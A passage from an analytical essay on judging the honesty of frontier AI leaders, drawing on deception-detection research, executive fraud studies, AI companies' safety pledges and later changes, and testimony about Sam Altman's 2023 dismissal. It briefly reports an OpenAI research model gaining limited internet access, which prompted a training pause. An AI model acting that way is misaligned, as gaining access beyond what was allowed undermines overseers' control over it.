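A large language model did slightly better than either, at 0.67, but probably not just from the content of the transcripts. Efe and colleagues had removed the names of companies and people, yet the model could still give the exact stock market ticker for 66% of the transcripts. When they gave it only a company's name and the date of the call, it scored 0.65. The model also came out in 2026, after the restatements, so its training data may have included which companies got into trouble. This problem is worse for anyone who pastes an interview with Altman or Musk into a chatbot and asks whether the speaker sounds honest. The chatbot's training data almost certainly included a great deal about both men, so its answer may reflect their reputation rather than the interview.

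Better technology has done little to make text-based lie detection more accurate. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 text-based lie detectors from 25 years of research and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements were lies. Large language models did no better than much simpler statistical methods. The detectors are less useful when lies are rare. When 90% of the statements belong to one class, such as true statements, average accuracy is about 84%, while a program that always chose that class would be right 90% of the time. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements that someone could fully verify, and the most common task was spotting fake reviews. Most of the work concerned invented stories, whereas a leader who misleads people is more likely to change or omit one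 detail in an otherwise true account.

Strategic Management Society's *A new study uses machine learning to predict CEO deception* describes research led by Steven Hyde, which found that financial analysts, who listen to executives for a living, tended to favour deceptive chief executives. This tendency was strongest among high-status analysts. Repeated exposure to a chief executive's lies reduced the effect. But Hyde's team identified the deceptive executives with a machine-learning model, so all the doubts above about what such models detect also apply to this finding.

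### Does someone who cheats at one thing cheat at others?

Arguments about a leader's character often start from something small, such as an exaggerated anecdote, and assume that the person behaves the same way when it matters. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this assumption on about 11,000 American schoolchildren. They gave the children chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. In one test, children marked their own papers without knowing that the researchers had already recorded their answers. In *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928), Hartshorne and May reported that cheating on one kind of test was only weakly correlated with cheating on another, typically at about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Children behaved more consistently when the situations were similar. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was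 mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations rather than a general trait.

Later psychologists thought this went too far, because any single test is a noisy measure. If each pair of tests has a correlation of r, then a child's total over k tests has the following correlation with the same child's total over k other tests:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and ten tests in each set, the correlation between the two sets' totals is 0.71. So a child's overall level of honesty is fairly stable, even though any one act reveals little about it. Predicting a single new act is still hard, because the total from ten tests has a correlation of only 0.38 with the result of an eleventh. An outsider who knows of ten separate occasions on which a leader did or didn't tell the truth can predict a fair amount about the leader's honesty over the next ten, but much less about whether any single statement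 will be true.

Modern experiments also find some consistency among adults. Jan Potters and Jan Stoop (2016) had people play a game in which only they knew whether they had earned the money they claimed, and later paid some of them too much by bank transfer. Among those overpaid, people whose claims in the game had been suspiciously high were less likely to report the error. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked government nurses in India to roll dice in private and report the score for payment. Nurses who reported improbably good scores were more likely to be absent from work without a valid reason. The sums in both studies were small, and the researchers had to infer cheating from improbably good results, which makes the true relationship hard to measure.

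Outsiders should therefore give most weight to conduct in situations like the one that worries them. For example, a leader's honesty with a previous board is better evidence than whether the leader cheats at golf.

### Records of past misconduct

Outsiders can use legal records without having to interpret facial expressions. In *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (working paper 2012, final version 2015), Davidson, Dey and Smith used private investigators to search the records of American chief executives. They compared 109 companies where the SEC had acted over accounting fraud with 109 similar companies where it had not. The records ranged from speeding tickets to drug offences and domestic violence. At the fraud companies, 20% of chief executives had a record, compared with 4.5% at the others.

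After adjusting for company performance and industry, Davidson and colleagues found that fraud was about 2.2 times as likely in a given year under a chief executive with a record. The SEC was about 7.5 times as likely to name such a chief executive personally as a perpetrator. Companies that hire people with records may differ in other ways, so the researchers also compared the chief executive with the finance chief at 75 of the fraud companies, and found that the one with a record was 42% more likely to be named.

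Davidson and colleagues also looked at luxury spending. They counted an executive as "unfrugal" if they owned a car that cost more than $75,000, a boat over 25 feet long, or a home worth more than twice the local norm. Unfrugal chief executives were no more likely than frugal ones to commit fraud themselves, but their companies had more fraud by other insiders and more honest accounting mistakes, which the researchers attributed to looser controls. *When Hiring CEOs, Focus on Character* (Dey, 2022) presents lavish spending as a warning sign for boards, and readers could easily miss that the study didn't link it to fraud by the chief executive. On this evidence, a leader's lavish spending is a reason to check the company's controls, but not a reason to think the leader is dishonest.

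Dey also describes research on a much more common behaviour, executives trading shares in their own companies. Executives with records made larger profits on these trades, and the profits rose with the seriousness of the offence. These trades can be legal, but unusually good timing suggests the trader may have used inside knowledge. Tighter company rules reduced the profits of executives with traffic tickets but had little effect on the profits of those with serious convictions.

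Past misconduct at work is a better predictor. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), followed every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had misconduct on their record, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to have new misconduct recorded. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm, often one that also had a bad record. Still, only about 3% of advisers with a record had new misconduct recorded in a given year, compared with about 0.6% of all advisers. The records also include customer complaints that firms settled, which are not proof of wrongdoing.

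Private life has some predictive value too. In 2015 hackers published the customer data of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana (2019) matched the data against about 11,000 police officers, financial advisers, executives and people whom the SEC had accused of white-collar offences. Police officers and advisers who had used the site were significantly more likely to have a record of professional misconduct, and companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used it were more than twice as likely to have committed corporate misconduct. The data identify only people who made a traceable payment to one website, so the "faithful" group will have included many unfaithful people. A rumour of an affair is much weaker evidence than a credit card record, and an outsider would be wrong to apply the same ratio to it.

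### Fraud that nobody catches

All the studies of executives above rely on misconduct that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, to estimate how much goes undiscovered. Andersen's clients had included about a fifth of large American public companies. After Enron's scandal broke in late 2001, those companies had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check their books carefully. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of the companies.

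The three economists counted frauds that had begun before the scandal and came to light after it. If Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, then the extra frauds found among them show what normally stays hidden. The arithmetic is simple:

share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud that is later caught / chance of catching a fraud

Their best estimate was that only a third of frauds come to light in normal times (24% to 45%), and that about 10% of large public companies are committing fraud in an average year. The new auditors will have missed some cases, which would make the true rate of fraud higher. It would be lower if Andersen's clients had been worse than average, though earlier research found little sign of this. All the cases are alleged frauds, because companies nearly always settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

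Undetected fraud could bias the findings about legal records in either direction. Some of the 109 supposedly honest companies in the comparison by Davidson and colleagues were probably committing fraud too, which would make a record look less predictive than it is. But investigators may look harder at executives with convictions, which would exaggerate the link between records and fraud. Davidson and colleagues tried to rule out the second bias by adjusting for press coverage and other kinds of visibility, but they concede that they could not do so completely.

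*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, the SEC and auditors played a smaller part in exposing these frauds than employees, journalists and industry regulators did. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or stood to receive a reward. Contracts that silence employees greatly reduce the evidence available to outsiders, partly because employees are so important in exposing fraud.

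### How many innocent people a record would flag

A legal record more than doubles the risk of fraud, but a board that rejected every candidate with a record would mostly reject people innocent of fraud. Suppose 2% of chief executives commit fraud, which is within the 1–4% range that Dyck and colleagues (2023) give for most measures of detected fraud. Then the risk for someone with a record is at most 2% × 2.2 = 4.4%, so over 95% of the rejected candidates would be innocent.

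Dey reports that 18% of the chief executives in a larger sample had a record. Among 1,000 chief executives, 180 would then have records and 20 would commit fraud, with about 7 in both groups. Rejecting everyone with a record would turn away about 173 people who don't commit fraud and still let in about 13 of the 20 who do.

With a base rate of 10%, to allow for undetected fraud, at least 78% of the flagged group would still be innocent. With the 2% base rate and the much larger ratio of 7.5 for being personally named, at least 85% would be innocent. Davidson and colleagues warn against applying the size of their effects to companies in general, because half of their sample were fraud cases. A record can still justify a few more hours of background checks.

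### Does power change people?

A leader's past may also be a poor guide to their future conduct if power changes how people behave. The evidence that power corrupts is weaker than the saying's fame suggests, and some findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies.

In one of the better experiments, Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders who decided how much real money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could choose options that enriched themselves but shrank the group's total. Among the 478 participants, leaders with more followers and a wider choice of options did this more often. In a second experiment with 240 people, leaders who had scored as more honest behaved better at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This is worrying for anyone relying on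 an honest leader to stay honest, though an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how someone would behave over ten years at the head of a company.

Other well-known findings have failed to replicate. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported in 2010, from an experiment with 42 participants, that standing in a "power pose" made people take more risks and changed their hormones. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 participants and found that the pose made people say they felt more powerful but changed neither their risk-taking nor their hormones. In two roadside studies, Paul Piff and colleagues (2012) reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. Minah Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated both studies and did not find the effect. These failures remove two of the most quoted reasons for thinking that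 power is harmful, but they don't show that it is harmless, because neither holding a pose nor driving an expensive car is the same as having power.

Fraud data on actual chief executives offer a little evidence against the idea that years in power make people more willing to commit fraud themselves. Davidson and colleagues found that the risk of fraud at a company rose by about 6% a year during the tenure of an unfrugal chief executive and fell by about 6% a year under a frugal one. But the chance that the chief executive was personally named in a fraud did not rise significantly with time in the job for either group. The sample is small, and time in office is only a rough measure of power.

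### From these samples to AI leaders

Nobody has studied the honesty of frontier AI leaders as a group, and there are only about five of them, too few for a statistical study. A trait that doubles the risk of dishonesty among hundreds of ordinary executives might not do so among people who got their jobs through such an unusual process, and their conduct could never show whether it does. Outsiders also know far more about Musk or Altman than any of these studies recorded about its subjects, and a speeding ticket adds almost nothing once they have sworn testimony about a particular event.

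Most of the archival studies also concern a different kind of dishonesty, such as false accounts or cheated customers. The main worry about AI leaders is that they will mislead people about what their systems can do and how well the company controls them. Someone can keep honest accounts and still mislead people about safety tests, just as the children Hartshorne and May studied could cheat on one test and not another.

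Pressure probably makes the base rate of dishonesty higher for AI leaders than for ordinary executives, though nobody knows by how much. Auditors use a checklist called the fraud triangle, which Davidson and colleagues also draw on. Its three requirements for fraud are a pressure or incentive, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets the person justify it. AI leaders are competing for enormous sums of money, and they control most of the information that could contradict them. Any leader who sincerely believes that a less careful rival will build advanced AI first can also easily find a justification. Caring about safety could therefore make a leader more willing to mislead people, so good intentions are not much reassurance about honesty.

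Heavy press coverage and lawsuits do raise the chance of getting caught. But exposing the hidden frauds at Andersen's former clients also took new auditors who had access to the books and a strong reason to distrust them. AI companies' safety claims don't routinely get that kind of examination, so the absence of a proven lie about safety is weaker evidence of honesty than a clean set of audited accounts.

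## Public promises compared with later conduct

Outsiders can build the kind of track record Goldman recommends by keeping a copy of an AI company's promises and checking what it did afterwards. The work is tedious, and published arguments about broken promises often skip part of it.

### How to check a promise

The first step is to record the exact words of a promise, with the date and the speaker. Later summaries tend to make a promise simpler and stronger than it was. The speaker matters because a promise in Altman's own post is better evidence about him than one in a policy that a team drafted.

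The next step is to write down what would count as keeping the promise: how much, by when, for whom, and what an outsider would be able to see. This has to come before looking at the company's conduct, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the reading that gives the desired verdict. The assessor then looks at what happened and how the company explains it.

A company has kept a promise if it did what the words required, and broken it if the promise came due and the company had not done so. It has revised the promise openly if it announced what it was dropping, and quietly if readers had to compare versions to find the change. Outsiders can't check the remaining promises, either because the wording is too vague or because the evidence is inside the company.

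Kept promises deserve more weight when they were costly to keep.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Its task was to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Compute is computing power, which AI researchers are often short of.

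Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, after both its leaders had resigned. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge, and that its leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for specialised chips even though the team never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1–2% in a 2026 report, on the oldest hardware. Quartz was mostly repeating Fortune, so the two count as one report. The New Yorker did its own reporting, but the team was small, and some of the same people may have spoken to both Fortune and the New Yorker.

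One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never made clear whether its pledge meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. On the second reading, the team was due 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then tripled, that would be only 1.7% of the new total, which falls within the New Yorker's range. The tripling is hypothetical, and Fortune's sources clearly thought the team had received far less than OpenAI promised. But a pledge that might mean either a fifth of the company's computing power or less than a fiftieth was badly drafted, and listeners naturally assumed it meant the larger figure.

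OpenAI's later statements are better evidence about Altman. When US senators asked in 2024 whether the company would honour the pledge, it answered that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety" over several years. At about the same time, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed, as it had said the previous July, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. That misstated the original pledge, which was for controlling superintelligent systems, whereas "safety efforts" could include filtering the output of current products.

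If the reports are accurate, OpenAI broke its promise to the team, then quietly changed its public promise to one that outsiders can't check without a breakdown of its computing power by purpose. Altman may not have remembered the pledge exactly, but he was wrong about its terms in a way that made OpenAI look better.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was an early safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Existing systems were at ASL-2. A system would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of someone using it to cause a catastrophe.

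In that document, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever its systems' capabilities grew faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. It also promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 system, and to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

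The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as Anthropic published each change before putting it into effect. Anthropic also foresaw loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A careful reader in 2023 would have known that the promise could change, but would not have expected Anthropic to change it just because competitors kept developing AI.

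The first promise Anthropic dropped was the one about ASL-4. The changelog entry for version 2.0, in October 2024, does not mention it. In the entry for version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to maintain the promise, because dangerous capabilities do not arrive grouped in neat levels. But the notice about version 2.1 on its web page covers only the looser commitment that replaced the promise. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, its first system with ASL-3 safeguards. A spokesperson told a journalist that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had a rigorous process for changing it. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, though the original promise had also covered detailed tests. Because Anthropic stated the change plainly only in the changelog, the revision was closer to quiet than open.

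Eight days before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic announced the change and explained it, mainly arguing that the dangers were more likely to come from many people misusing the system than from an employee stealing it. The timing was still convenient, because Anthropic never had to show that it met the stricter standard.

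Anthropic made a major change to its safety commitments on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, but states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It now promises to delay its most capable systems only when it has a clear lead or has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safety measures. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition is met, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

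Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement: its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. The Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite replied that the company had always been able to revise it, but he accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. That impression was reasonable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI also interprets the original policy as a commitment to pause.

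The policy change belongs in the "openly revised" class if Anthropic is correct that it had not yet reached the point where the old policy required a pause. Outsiders have to take its word for that. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds, for AI that can do AI research.

Anthropic has also kept promises. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that Claude Opus 4 needed them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised sabotage risk reports for later, more capable models, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. It has reported completing two goals from the safety roadmap that came with version 3.0. In 2024 it volunteered a list of lapses, including a set of tests finished three days late, though it then doubled the permitted interval between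 tests from three months to six. The company described the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, whereas the promise it withdrew could have stopped its main work.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. That sounds very like the 2023 commitment, and outsiders should interpret it in light of the history above. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

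### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Some people say that Amodei also made a promise in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to him that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen has described a conversation in October 2022 that left him with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build leading systems for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its peers on most of the common tests.

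Anthropic employees have reportedly answered that this was never an explicit commitment, though it may have been the company's strategy for a while. Amodei's public statements at the time fit either account. He said on a podcast in March 2023 that "we shouldn't be racing ahead", but also that safety work needed systems reasonably close to the state of the art.

Without a text, outsiders cannot tell what would have counted as keeping this promise, so it is uncheckable. The testimony still has some weight because Moskovitz and Branwen each spoke to Amodei and did not merely hear the story from each other. However, Branwen knew that others shared his impression when he wrote about it, which may have influenced his memory. Amodei's candour depends on whether he knew that an investor had misunderstood him and did not correct the misunderstanding, which no public evidence settles.

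### Google and xAI

In July 2023 Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on all significant new public releases of their most powerful models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all users of its Gemini app within days, but did not publish a safety report until mid-April, and that report contained little detail. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that the documentation would follow. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a similar pledge made at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and had tested the model rigorously.

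The White House commitment set no deadline, so Google can say it complied. But a system that anyone can use is a public release, whatever the company calls it, and a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the product.

Hassabis is more directly connected with Google's removal, in February 2025, of its list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list dated from 2018 and included weapons and some kinds of surveillance. On the day it was removed, Hassabis and a colleague published a post that explained the new principles by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. They did not say explicitly that the old prohibitions had gone, and journalists found the deletion by comparing the pages. Journalists have also reported that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders obtained a promise that its technology would not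 be used for military purposes. If so, Hassabis was defending the end of a restriction he had once insisted on. He may well have changed his mind in the eleven years between.

xAI was among the companies that promised at Seoul, in May 2024, to publish a safety framework by the next summit in February 2025. It met the deadline with a draft, which covered only future systems and came with a promise of a revised version within three months. That date passed, and TechCrunch reported that xAI's official channels had not acknowledged it. The new version appeared in August, more than three months late. Little harm came of the delay, and nobody needs to suspect deceit. But the promise was cheap to keep and xAI had chosen the date, so the lapse suggests that safety paperwork had a low priority at a company Musk controlled.

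### Scoring many promises at once

A critic can make almost any company look good or bad by choosing which promises to discuss. Scoring every company on the same list of promises avoids this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and applied it to 16 companies. They gave credit only for what the companies had publicly disclosed.

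OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy to steal a trained AI system. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study measures how far companies let outsiders check their promises, which is closer to candour than to promise-keeping. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero, so a zero does not show that a company left its weights unprotected. Likewise, OpenAI could have broken the compute pledge and still scored high, because that pledge was not one of the eight commitments.

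The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including their safety frameworks and how they share information. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The grades depend partly on the panel's view of good practice, and the institute has called for a halt to the most advanced AI development. A company that made few promises and kept them all would still do badly, so a low grade is not evidence that a company's leader is dishonest.

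### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, which collects the case against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), they drew on legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts to raise doubts about the company's leaders and its commitment to safety, and called for reforms.

Much of the dossier's material was already public, so it adds little evidence for anyone who had followed the news. The compilers were also looking for faults, so even if every entry is accurate, the dossier can't show how often OpenAI kept its promises.

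It works much better as an index, because some entries lead to documents that outsiders can read, such as Altman's statements about former employees' vested equity and his answer to the Senate about his own equity. Another entry concerns the cap OpenAI set on investors' returns in 2019, which limited the first backers to 100 times their money and gave the rest to the nonprofit. OpenAI's own announcements confirm both the cap and the decision to drop it. Altman said in May 2025 that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but did not with many strong competitors. OpenAI therefore revised this promise openly, and investors gained a great deal from the change.

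### Changing one's mind

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on the risks of AI, published a long case against Anthropic in November 2025. He alleged that its leaders had quietly weakened the company's scaling policy, lobbied against regulation they claimed to favour, and told different people different things about their aims. One Anthropic employee replied that he had non-public information supporting very different conclusions, that some of the claims came from people he knew had lied about the company, and that he disputed how other claims were framed.

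Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Samin had evidence of "various shady things" and that someone should collect it. But he objected that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that Samin had not asked how much of the gap between words and actions came from such changes. He also thought "untrustworthy" was too crude a verdict without a standard of comparison, such as other AI companies or companies in general. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, which would give him little motive to defend a competitor.

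Samin's best argument addresses the objection that Anthropic's leaders were simply learning. If they were, he wrote, their changes of view would look like a random walk, but they keep moving towards a less cautious company. The reasoning is sound. Someone with good reason to expect to hold a different opinion next year should adopt it now, so honest changes of mind shouldn't follow a predictable direction. If five independent revisions were each as likely to tighten a policy as to loosen it, the chance of all five loosening it would be 1 in 32.

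The changes may not be "separate". If Anthropic learned that rivals and governments would not slow down, it might loosen five promises for that one reason, which would count as a single change of mind. Samin was also collecting the changes that looked bad, and Anthropic has tightened some rules too. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Founders who are honest but too optimistic will also make promises that they later have to loosen, and will hardly ever make ones that they have to tighten.

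A series of loosened promises is only modest evidence of deceit, but it is much stronger evidence that the next promise that is hard to keep will also be loosened. An outsider can decide whether to rely on that promise without settling whether its maker is sincere.

Where sincerity does matter, how much notice a company gave can help to separate a change of mind from a lie. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which left lawmakers and customers no time to object beforehand, but by its own account it acted before the old promise had come due. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's compute pledge from journalists.

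Outsiders can also test a company's stated reasons for changing a promise, especially whether those reasons were new. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that competitors might not pause, so that part of its explanation is weak. Its discovery that tests often can't show whether a system has crossed a threshold is more convincing, because the company could only learn this by running the tests.

Knowing who gained from a changed promise is less useful than it seems, because honest people also seek release mainly from promises that have become burdensome. Anthropic certainly gained from rewriting its policy. The employee who led the rewrite has written that, under the old policy, declaring that a system had crossed certain thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and that its leaders thought such systems might well arrive within two years.

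Leaders' private statements would be the best evidence. A leader who repeats a promise in public after deciding to abandon it is lying, however good the reasons for the decision. The same employee says he began pressing for the change in February 2025. In May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. The employee's efforts don't show that Amodei had decided by then. Internal messages from those months might, and a court or regulator could demand them.

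### Pauses, delays and warnings

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused AI training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to a headline on Fortune's *OpenAI* page. The pause covered only some of its training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a second pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

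Idle chips and researchers are expensive, so OpenAI's two pauses within a few months are some evidence that it will accept a loss for safety. But each pause followed an incident that OpenAI had to deal with anyway, and a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might have paused too. A pause before anything had gone wrong would be stronger evidence. Anthropic did something like this in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November and made OpenAI famous. Anthropic's delay looks very costly in hindsight, but nobody could be sure of that at the time, and outsiders have mainly Anthropic's own account of its motives.

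Sceptics say that even warnings and delays are a form of marketing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The restriction drew a great deal of attention to the model. Two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with added safeguards. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but was unsure how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

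The warning was therefore at least partly true, and a true warning can also help sales. To judge whether a leader believes such warnings, outsiders should look for ones that hurt the company, for instance by putting customers off or by supporting a rule that would restrict it more than its rivals.

### What does Amodei think about handing decisions to AI?

On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, then said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

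Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions, so Amodei could have made the remarks Axios cited and still hold the view he stated afterwards. Some employees' beliefs are also weak evidence of his, especially at a company where people constantly argue about such questions. Altman and Wang work for competitors, and their statements are no evidence of what Amodei said.

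Proof that he misled the public would have to include his own words, with enough context to tell whether he was talking about particular tasks or about government. A recording or message in which he told staff that AI should rule would directly contradict his denial. Without one, the report is a reason to ask him more specific questions, such as which decisions he would never give to an AI system, and to keep a dated copy of his answers.

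## What former colleagues have said

Former colleagues can report things outsiders never see, such as what a chief executive told the board in private. The fullest testimony about a frontier AI leader's honesty concerns Sam Altman, because OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023 and many of the people involved later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

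On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and director. The board said, without giving examples, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023).

The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

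The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of the Monday after Altman's dismissal, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. In the letter, they complained that the board had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Murati and Sutskever signed it. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported Altman's reinstatement on 22 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, under a new chairman, Bret Taylor.

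The letter that 97% of OpenAI's staff signed is weak evidence of Altman's honesty, though OpenAI's lawyers used it as a character reference at the trial. Murati and Sutskever signed it even though both had told the board that Altman misled people. Sutskever later said he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Toner attributed the letter to fear of Altman, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Employees with shares also stood to lose a lot if OpenAI collapsed. Most of these reasons would have applied whether or not Altman was honest, and few of the signers could have known what he told the board.

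### Questions to ask about an accusation

Five questions help outsiders judge what a colleague says about a leader. Did the witness see or hear the event, or learn of it from someone else? Did anyone write it down at the time, before people took sides? Does the account name an event that a document or another person could confirm? Does the witness gain if others believe the account? Would the witness have believed the claim without hearing it from the other accusers?

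A bad answer to one of these questions doesn't make an account false. People with a motive to accuse someone are often right, and sometimes there were no other witnesses.

### Mira Murati

Murati's account matters most because much of the other evidence came from her. In recorded testimony heard in court in May 2026, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). The Standard reports that she answered "Not always," after a long pause, when a lawyer asked whether she had thought him honest by the autumn of 2023.

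Murati's most specific allegation concerns the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews OpenAI's models before release. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through this board. Murati heard the statement herself, and she passed on screenshots about the episode in 2023, long before the trial. Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman was supposedly relaying, could say what he had told Altman. But Kwon might have said something ambiguous that Altman repeated in good faith, so the messages between the two men would be better evidence than either man's memory.

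Murati had criticised Altman even earlier, in a list she wrote to him on 30 September 2022. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the list in detail. She said that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear them from others. She wrote this about two years before she left OpenAI, so a wish to help her own company can't explain it. But the criticisms Field describes are about poor management, not lying, and in her deposition Murati called her concerns "completely management related". The list is therefore good evidence that she found Altman hard to work for, but weak evidence that he deceived her.

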